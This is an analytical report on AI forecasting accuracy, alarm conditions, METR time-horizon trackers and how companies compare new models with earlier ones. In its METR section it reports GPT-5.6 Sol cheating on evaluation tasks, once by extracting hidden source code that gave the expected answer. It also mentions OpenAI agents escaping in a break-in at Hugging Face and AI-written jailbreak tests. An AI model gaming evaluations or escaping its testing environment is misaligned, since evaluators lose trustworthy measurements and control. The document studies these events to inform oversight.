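Researchers have checked several sets of AI forecasts against what happened. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, brought together 169 people to make predictions about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the group's predictions on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers.

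Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited online by the AI Digest project. The table also includes a forecast from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo.

| Made in | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Best score on MATH (school competition problems), June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
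| 2021 | Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| 2022 | AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
| Around the start of 2025 | Best score on Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Around the start of 2025 | Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
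| Around the start of 2025 | Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Around the start of 2025 | Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |
| April 2025 | Best score on SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |

The early forecasters greatly underestimated AI progress. They expected models to pass 50 percent on MATH in 2025, a forecast Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, but a model did so three years earlier. He then spent an hour with his research group making his own forecasts, which he published. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scores them alongside everyone else's.

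The forecasters of 2025 predicted benchmark scores much more accurately than earlier forecasters, and even overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. This doesn't show that forecasters learned, since they were different people with an unusually strong interest in AI. The overestimate may also be partly due to flaws in the benchmark, because an OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that many of the problems models kept failing had faulty test cases.

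In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the actual results on four AI benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6 percent. On the Olympiad question, their Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84, respectively. Both groups expected green hydrogen and carbon capture to advance faster than they did, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual members of both failed to beat formulas that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend.

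The 2025 survey's error about public opinion bears most directly on creeping normalization. Three-quarters of the respondents thought that AI able to do every job had more than a 10 percent chance of leading to something like human extinction. The respondents predicted most of the benchmark gains but greatly overestimated the rise in public concern. They expected the share of Americans who named technology as the nation's top problem to rise about fourfold, but it rose from roughly 0.4 to 0.6 percent, in a year when the best FrontierMath score went from 2 to 40.7 percent. The poll is a crude measure of concern, since a person can worry about AI and worry more about prices.

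The forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI's risk ratings would rise. They gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65 percent for autonomy. All three rose, for an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50 percent each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April. Entries should therefore use a source that the company in question cannot rewrite.

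### How the AI 2027 authors graded themselves

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland, a co-author, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that he and his co-authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's median for the scenario's key step, an AI better than any human programmer, was 2030.

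The Brier score doesn't suit a single story with no probabilities attached, so the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures pace. A quantity that has made half the predicted gain in the time allowed has a pace of 50 percent. The paper puts the overall pace at roughly 65 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised the overall figure to 70–90 percent.

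Those two grades don't cover the same predictions. The authors dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, which included the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 forecasts of computing power from the later one. They disclosed this, and it is reasonable to retire old items, but a reader who compares only the headline figures will think that the world sped up more than it did. The first grade also depends on how the predictions are weighted, since seven of the 15 concerned computing power. Averaging by category gave 58–66 percent, while taking the median of the individual predictions gave 84 percent.

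The forecasters also had to decide which of their own forecasts to grade. AI progress on longer coding tasks was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had shown readers that year, which contained an error. They reported both numbers in the grading.

The lowest grade, 17 percent, was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. Replying to a critic on Second Thoughts, an AI 2027 author explains that this figure came mostly from a revised estimate of uplift at the start. As an invented example, suppose the forecast was a rise from 1.2 to 1.5 in a year, and the forecasters later decided that the true rise was from 1.05 to 1.25. The real gain of 0.2 was two-thirds of the predicted 0.3, but the gain measured from the old starting point was only 0.05, or 17 percent of the prediction.

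In the scenario, uplift reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR's November estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving was also 1.9. The first figure describes a fictional company's research and the second a real company's models, but the scenario may still have been closer on this point than its authors thought when they graded it.

They count public concern as their biggest miss, on the same poll question that the survey's forecasters also got wrong, and wonder whether they should have chosen a better measure. They may be right, because AI does seem to get more attention than it did a year ago. But people are most likely to notice a measure's flaws when it shows they were wrong, which is a good reason to record a second measure at the start.

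Kokotajlo had some standing as a forecaster because of an earlier scenario he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his coauthors, jokes that he "got it all right" before listing the exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen.

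### A forecast date that moved later

Since 2020 the forecasting website Metaculus has asked when "weakly general AI" will become publicly known. In spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the median forecast was around 2026. In late July 2026, according to Metaculus's list of questions, the median was August 2028. Forecasters pushed the date back by about two years while models went from failing most school competition problems to winning Olympiad gold.

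Some of this is just the passage of time. Suppose someone in 2023 gave a 50 percent chance of arrival by mid-2026 and 75 percent by 2031. If mid-2026 comes without the event and they have learned nothing else, their new median should be 2031, because that date splits the remaining probability in half. Moving it only to 2028 would mean that they now expected faster AI progress than they did in 2023, and their median would have gone from about three years away to about two.

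The wording also explains some of it. A single system must pass a demanding Turing test, solve at least 90 percent of a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn to explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Its training data must include fewer than ten such SAT exams. Developers train today's leading models on much of the internet, so a strict reader could disqualify all of them. The Turing test copies a competition that no longer runs. Forecasters who have noticed these problems may be predicting when somebody will run the tests and how strictly Metaculus will judge them.

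That would be learning about the question rather than about AI. Forecasters' standards may also have drifted. A forecaster who in 2020 would have called GPT-5 a clear pass might now require more from a "reliable" performance in conversation. We can't distinguish these explanations from the headline date. Separate forecasts for each of the four tests would help, because if only the Turing test's date slipped, that would suggest forecasters were reading that test more strictly.

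The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it comes. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the Institute's expert panel agrees that it exists. The definition the panelists must apply is fairly exact, but if their sense of what counts as outperforming a professional changes over the years, the arrival date will change too.

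Questions about a panel's future opinions are easy to misreport. In an early report, the Forecasting Research Institute presented an answer to such a question as though it were the probability of the event itself. Readers objected, and the institute corrected the report and the announcement, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Observations that would change a view

A prediction states what someone expects, but an alarm condition can be an observation they think very unlikely. The observation needs to be much more likely if the danger is real than if it is not.

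Suppose an official gives a 5 percent chance to a serious loss of control over AI within two years. She estimates a 40 percent chance that a model will copy itself to outside computers unprompted if that danger is real, and a 5 percent chance if it isn't. If this happens, Bayes' rule raises her estimate of the danger from 5 percent to about 30. If two years pass without it, her estimate should fall to about 3 percent. Someone who would raise their estimate after the event but would not lower it at all after a long quiet period is not really treating the event as a test.

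Predictions can come true early without setting off any alarm. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same experts thought AI would probably not reach eight hours until about 2030. AI Futures puts the current doubling time at four to four and a half months. At that rate, going from 1.5 hours to eight, which is fewer than two and a half doublings, would take less than a year.

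In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* noted that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Each panelist has a dated record of their forecasts. But the published questions ask only for numbers, not what anyone would do if AI reached those numbers early.

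### What a warning shot would have to do

A 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong lists eight conditions under which a harmful event would push governments to act. The table applies them to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

| Condition | What it means | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually happens | Met |
| Timely | It comes while people can still respond | Met |
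| Visceral | It makes an impression on people | Weak, since the public saw little damage |
| Sudden | It happens in a short time | Met, over about three days |
| Unexpected | It falls outside what the audience thought plausible | Partly, since OpenAI had underestimated the model but others had long warned of such escapes |
| Attributed | People blame AI for it | Met, since OpenAI identified its own agents |
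| Backlash | It turns people against further development, not towards more AI | Partly, since OpenAI paused some training and then resumed |
| Response available | Someone has a workable policy ready | Weak, since the safeguards OpenAI required applied before release, not during testing |

According to the proposal, there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response. A pandemic that someone started with AI help would be shocking enough to serve as a warning, but investigators still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and proving that a chatbot had helped would be even harder. Governments might then want more AI to design vaccines. After a cyberattack on a power grid, companies would probably argue that only AI can defend against AI. Anthropic made roughly that argument in 2025, when it disclosed that attackers had used Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign.

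These conditions conflict with naming alarms in advance, because an event moves people only if they did not expect it. Anyone who has spent years predicting AI-assisted cyberattacks will not be alarmed when one happens. Writing down a low probability may help, because a minister with a 5 percent estimate on file cannot easily claim that everyone expected the event.

Only a few of the conditions that people named in advance have since been met, but these cases suggest that meeting a condition does not reliably prompt a response. In 2021 a LessWrong user published a list of possible alarms with a probability for each. One was a company spending $100 billion on computing in a single year, which he gave a 20 percent chance of being a valid alarm. Several technology companies have since planned to spend more than that, mostly on data centers, and investors have mainly debated the returns. About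 three years after the list was published, another reader checked it and found that some signs had nearly arrived, but he thought the link between sign and response looked close to random. The red line on autonomous cyberattacks that scientists drew in Beijing in 2024 has not prompted a clearer response.

Company thresholds for biology did produce a response in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI turned on the safeguards they had promised. The difference is probably that these thresholds came with a specific action and someone with the power to take it, while the published lists had neither.

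### Who changed their minds

In January 2023, ChatGPT got a D on a labor economics midterm set by the economist Bryan Caplan, as he reported in *AI Bet!*. Caplan argued that at least 95 percent of hyped technologies disappoint, and he bet Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, that no AI would earn A's on five of Caplan's six most recent exams by January 30, 2029. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class.

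Caplan admits to surprise and "no small dismay" in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He first suspected that his own blog post had entered the model's training data, but several knowledgeable friends assured him that it had not. He tested this in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* with an exam he had written since, and the model scored 74 out of 90, where 50 earned an A. Barnett had meanwhile graded the first exam himself and also awarded an A, but in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* he was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet. Each man interpreted the results against his own side of the bet, which had written terms and almost six years left to run.

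Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their forecasts in both directions. Their forecasts got later during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update attributes this mostly to faster measured progress on coding tasks. Another reason is awkward, because Kokotajlo changed his criterion after seeing the candidate, as the participants in the hiring experiments did. He had thought such an AI would need to handle tasks that take a skilled person three years, and he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He may well have learned something, and because he published the change, others can judge whether it was justified.

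By August, three methods of forecasting this milestone agreed closely, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the same authors chose the inputs to all three, and they concede in a footnote that they may have unconsciously leaned towards what they already believed. They also clarified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They hadn't made this clear before, so their older dates aren't all forecasts of the same thing.

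The expert panel's views changed much less. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and farming a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of those who answered both times, 15 percent raised their rating by more than a point and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point, so much of the change may be noise.

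Forecasting scores may not give people much reason to change their minds. In the tournament, accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risk of human extinction. In the 2025 survey, people who expected transformative AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the year's developments about equally well. A worried forecaster and a calm one can both score well and still disagree, unless they look for questions they would answer differently. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, differ mainly on how much benchmark scores mean, so another year of benchmark forecasts would probably not resolve their disagreement.

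## Long-run trend trackers

In March 2023, GPT-4 could complete about half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person three or four minutes. Most users probably remember it instead as a chatbot that wrote startlingly good essays, and they compare that memory with the model they use now. A trend tracker lets them compare two measurements on the same scale, the earlier one recorded before anyone knew what would follow.

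A trend tracker is easier to set up than a threshold because nobody has to decide in advance which reading is dangerous. But its scale has to stay the same while AI systems improve enormously, and so far researchers have had to rebuild their scales about once a year.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known tracker is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal."

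METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks (now about 230) in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. If it has no usable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.

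The model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results, which it weights so that a large family of similar tasks does not dominate. The curve gives the chance *p* that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

The fitted values of *h* and β are the ones that best match the results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half whatever β is, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

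In March 2026, METR found a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, and its figures imply a β of about 0.6. At that β, the model completes a one-hour task about 81 percent of the time and a 24-hour task about 40 percent of the time. Because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, the 80 percent horizon is only about 70 minutes. That figure is a better guide to what the model can do dependably, but most headlines use the 12-hour one.

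A horizon measures how hard tasks are, based on how long they take people, though people often misread it as how long the AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon means the AI succeeds about half the time on average across two-hour tasks, not on each one. METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people whose times METR uses are new to the project, like freelancers on their first day, so an employee who knows it might need much less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

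### From 3.5 minutes to 320

In January 2026 METR switched from its original 170 tasks to a set of 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table shows seven of them, with horizons in minutes.

| Model | Released | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
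| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is about 91 times as long as GPT-4's on the new tasks and 54 times as long on the original tasks. Both figures are uncertain. METR's interval is 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5, so if GPT-4 is at the high end and Opus 4.5 at the low end, the factor could be as low as 25. Even a 25-fold increase in under three years is far larger than any change a user would have noticed when upgrading from one model to the next.

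The same proportional increase in time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that task difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between 2 and 30 minutes, extra length barely made tasks harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The step from 3.5 minutes to 320 contains about six and a half doublings, and roughly three of them fall below 30 minutes.

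### Joining an old scale to a new one

When statisticians replace the basket of goods in a price index, they price both baskets in the same period and scale the old series by the ratio. No single ratio converts METR's old horizons to its new ones, because changing the tasks affected models differently. The horizon of the November version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent.

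METR could not easily run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it kept their old values unconverted and joined them to the new series in what it calls a "stitched" trend. Measured over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days both before and after the change. This match is weaker evidence that the trend held, because both versions use the same values for the earliest three points. Where METR had new measurements, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when measured from 2023, and from 109 to 89 when measured from 2024.

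METR thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Of the 228 tasks, 155 came from the original set, and METR had changed the definition or the human time of 53 of those. It also switched to different testing software, which had only a small effect. METR ran the new tasks on the first GPT-4 and one other model shortly before the developer withdrew those models. Measurements like these can link two scales, but a tracker needs to make them before the developer retires the old model.

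### The correction and the ceiling

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, which had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve crosses the 50 percent mark further to the right for strong models, so their horizons had come out too long. METR reports that the fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The penalty had also tended to shorten weak models' horizons, so the correction probably narrowed the gap between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 by raising GPT-4's horizon and lowering Opus 4.5's.

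The size of the correction shows how little data METR had on long tasks. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Results for the strongest models therefore depend heavily on how the curve is fitted. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on trivial tasks flatten the curve and can raise the estimate. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from five public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

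By February METR was already calling the new set "nearly saturated". On May 8 it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
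|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of at least a year and a half of progress if the figure doubles every four months. METR had a rule for this case before it saw the model, which would normally settle which figure to use, but it still declined to treat 11.3 hours as a robust measurement. That seems right, because when cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats on a task it could have done honestly looks weaker than it is, and nobody can tell from the record how often that happened.

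METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A working week is almost 700 times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

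Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. These tasks may be the most valuable part of the update because models have plenty of room to improve on them.

Estimates of the pace of progress have been much steadier than estimates of any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, all the horizons shift together and the doubling time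 doesn't change. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, and ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

### The Epoch index and other trackers

The research group Epoch AI combines scores on dozens of benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from those scores, without timing people. Two models that took different tests can be placed on the same scale if a third model took both tests. Suppose an old model and the third model both score 60 percent on an old test, and on a harder new test the third model scores 20 percent and a newer model scores 50. The newer model then ranks above the old one. Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models near the top score on easy ones, without the abrupt break that METR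 had in January.

The drawback is that a point on the index means nothing by itself. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. Epoch estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, which would be a doubling about every 4.3 months. OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, or a doubling every 3.7 months, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Both agree well with METR's doubling times, but partly because the rule of thumb came from models METR had already measured.

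Both trackers also lean towards tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI found a speed-up in AI progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train a model on whether its answer was right. It warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

An index can also produce different estimates for the same company. In November, METR used Anthropic's version to estimate that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic had put the same acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). As thezvi points out, someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace changed just once, with a jump at Claude Mythos. METR also cautioned that progress may have been unusually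 slow in the earlier years it used for comparison, which would make any later pace look fast.

The UK government runs a tracker through its AI Security Institute. The Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from around 10 percent in early 2024. It estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could do unaided was doubling about every eight months, and by May 2026 the Institute's cyber results were ahead of that trend. Because the Institute groups tasks by the skill a person would need, officials can understand its results without knowing what a time horizon is.

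OpenAI has started to track how well its agents do on real work. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Naam adjusts the OpenAI data for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and calculates that the agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long.

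He concludes that the famous charts are wrong about the real world, and he is largely right about current ability. METR estimates that an expert who knows the project might be several times faster than its paid testers, and real work is messier than its tasks. His claim that real ability is growing much more slowly than the charts imply rests on only a few months of data. OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports, and it warns that staff may have given agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved. If staff saved the harder jobs for better models, the success rate would understate the gains. This is creeping normalization within the measurement, since people's idea of a reasonable thing to ask an AI shifts while the label "two to four hours" stays the same. METR's fixed tasks avoid that problem, but they are less realistic.

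### How people read a trend

A good data series helps only if viewers see how much has changed. The closest evidence comes from climate research. In 2025 Grace Liu and colleagues published experiments in which 799 people saw either a chart of a town's winter temperatures over several decades or a chart of whether its lake had frozen each winter. Both charts described the same warming, but people who saw the lake chart rated the impact of climate change about 0.4 standard deviations higher. A randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61 percent of the time.

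Follow-up experiments suggested that the yes-or-no chart works by creating an illusion of a sudden shift. An AI version might mark, for each year, whether any model could complete a task that takes a person a full day. This chart would be accurate and would probably worry people more than a rising line, but partly because they would misread it. The study also measured opinions minutes after people saw a chart and did not test whether they later acted differently.

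METR's chart usually has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each doubling takes up the same height, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Alessandro Romano and colleagues tested such axes in 2020 with charts of American COVID-19 deaths. When asked which of two weeks had more deaths, 84 percent of people who saw an ordinary axis answered correctly, compared with 41 percent of those who saw a logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also predicted future deaths less accurately, and the two groups differed in how worried they were and which policies they preferred. A Canadian experiment by Semra Sevi and colleagues, published the same year, found that the axis did not affect support for confinement. The evidence that the axis affects understanding therefore seems stronger than the evidence that it affects policy preferences.

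A linear axis can also mislead readers about AI progress. On a chart tall enough for Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, GPT-4 would sit about 1 percent of the way up, and everything before 2025 would look close to zero. Readers would see a sudden jump even though the doubling time had changed only moderately. Publishing both linear and logarithmic charts takes little effort and would probably help.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment of this kind with AI charts. There are signs that people struggle with them. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review described METR's original plot as often misinterpreted. Researchers could easily run a test by showing people the same series on both kinds of axis, or as a list of dated milestones, and asking what a model released in a year will be able to do.

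### When the trend becomes the baseline

A tracker meant to stop people from treating the latest model as normal can lead them to treat the latest rate of change as normal. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged the model a "low-risk incremental improvement" and described its time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes as on trend. The judgment was reasonable because METR had already assessed a similar model, found no important change in design, and put the top of its estimated range for the horizon at under six hours.

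But a much more capable model could also be "on trend". If the horizon doubles every four months, a model exactly on trend a year later has a horizon of over 21 hours. In June 2026, when its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. METR was open about this. It also considered the more important question of whether Sol could fully automate AI research, and thought it could not. Still, using the trend in place of a failed measurement assumes that the model is on trend, which the measurement was meant to check.

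No well-known government decision has depended on one of these series. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses task lengths to describe progress to governments, but it does not recommend policies. The closest thing to a binding use is Anthropic's AI research threshold, which the company had set in writing. An index of benchmark scores helped outsiders argue that the company had reached the threshold, but the company made the decision.

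"Counting the books while the library burns", a 2013 conservation paper by David Lindenmayer, Maxine Piggott and Brendan Wintle, describes species that scientists monitored until they died out, locally or everywhere, with no plan to intervene. The Christmas Island pipistrelle, a tiny Australian bat, is a well-known example. Surveys recorded its decline from the 1990s onwards. By the time the government approved an attempt to capture the remaining bats for breeding, in mid-2009, the team could find only one and could not catch it. Nobody has heard the species since August 26 of that year.

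Lindenmayer and his coauthors wanted every monitoring program to state in advance what level of decline would trigger action and what the action would be, and to show that it could detect a decline early enough to matter. AI trackers mostly lack both the trigger and the action. OpenAI argues that laboratories should have to report indicators of AI speeding up its own development. Such reporting would give the public a better record but would not by itself oblige anyone to respond.

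Monitoring can change opinion even without a trigger. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes METR's November report as the most influential new evidence behind a sharp rise in alarm among people who worry about AI, and some people who had been more skeptical have partly changed their minds. The bat's decline also alarmed the biologists who recorded it, but they had no agreement, made while bats were still plentiful, to send out the capture team once the count fell to a certain level.

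A trigger based on an AI tracker would need to specify more than a number. Suppose a government had said in January 2026 that a 50 percent horizon above 16 hours would lead to mandatory outside testing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's usual method gives 11.3 hours, but the interval extends to 40 hours. Testing would have begun if the rule required the developer to rule out a crossing, but not if it required proof of one. The rule would also have to name the set of tasks, settle how to score cheating, and provide for METR replacing the tasks before the end of the year. It could avoid much of this by also treating the loss of a reliable reading as a trigger. METR's May 8 notice would then have been enough to start the testing.

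## Comparing new models with earlier ones

Trend trackers show how far AI systems have come over several years. A company deciding whether to release a model needs a narrower comparison, and its conclusion can depend on which comparison it picks.

| Compared with | Example | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company's previous model | GPT-6 Astra's test results beside those of GPT-5.6 Sol | A slow rise over many releases |
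| A fixed older model | Claude Opus 5 against models from before Claude Mythos Preview | Changes on tests that the company has since replaced |
| Rivals' models | Looser safeguards after a rival's careless release | Risk that several companies add together |
| A world without AI | Help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Whether holding back this one model would protect anyone |

### How small steps add up

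Suppose a company will release any model that is at most 20 percent riskier than the last one. If every release uses the full allowance, ten releases multiply the original risk by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, without breaking the rule. If the company instead compares each new model with the same earlier one, the first such release passes and the second fails, because it is 44 percent riskier than the original. Ten releases may not take long. Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 between May 28 and July 24, 2026.

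A tighter margin doesn't really solve this. To keep the total rise over ten releases below 20 percent, the company would have to limit each increase to about 1.8 percent, and safety tests are far less precise than that.

Even a 20 percent increase in a model's rate of misbehavior is hard to detect. Suppose one model misbehaves in 10 percent of test runs and its successor in 12 percent. With 500 runs of each, evaluators would find a statistically significant difference less than one time in five. An 80 percent chance of finding it would take about 3,800 runs of each. If the rate rose by 20 percent with every release, evaluators using 500 runs could honestly report no significant change each time. But the fifth successor would misbehave in about 25 percent of runs, and 500 runs would easily distinguish it from the original model.

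This is the worst case. Companies also improve their safeguards between releases, so real risk can fall as well as rise. A fixed reference model is useful either way because it shows the total change.

### Astra against Sol

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. Out of 100 such requests, Sol would let 41 through and Astra eight or nine. Both models faced the same kind of attack, so this is good evidence that Astra resists those attacks better.

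This result is weaker evidence about the attacks that Astra will face. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that other AI models wrote the jailbreak prompts, with instructions to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI therefore calls the older models' lower scores "expected". As a precaution, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in Astra's training. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over a conversation. But people will write new jailbreaks for Astra now that they can use it, and the 91.5 percent figure can't include those.

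The figure also leaves out ordinary use. OpenAI gives each model an average safety score, from 0 to 1, on cybersecurity conversations from real traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.983 and Astra scored slightly lower, at 0.970. The smaller GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI added to the card on September 22, scored 0.957, a decline the company described as modest. Its shortfall from a perfect score is about two and a half times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. All three did better than GPT-5.5, which scored 0.928, so whether the series shows a decline or an improvement depends on which earlier model is used for comparison.

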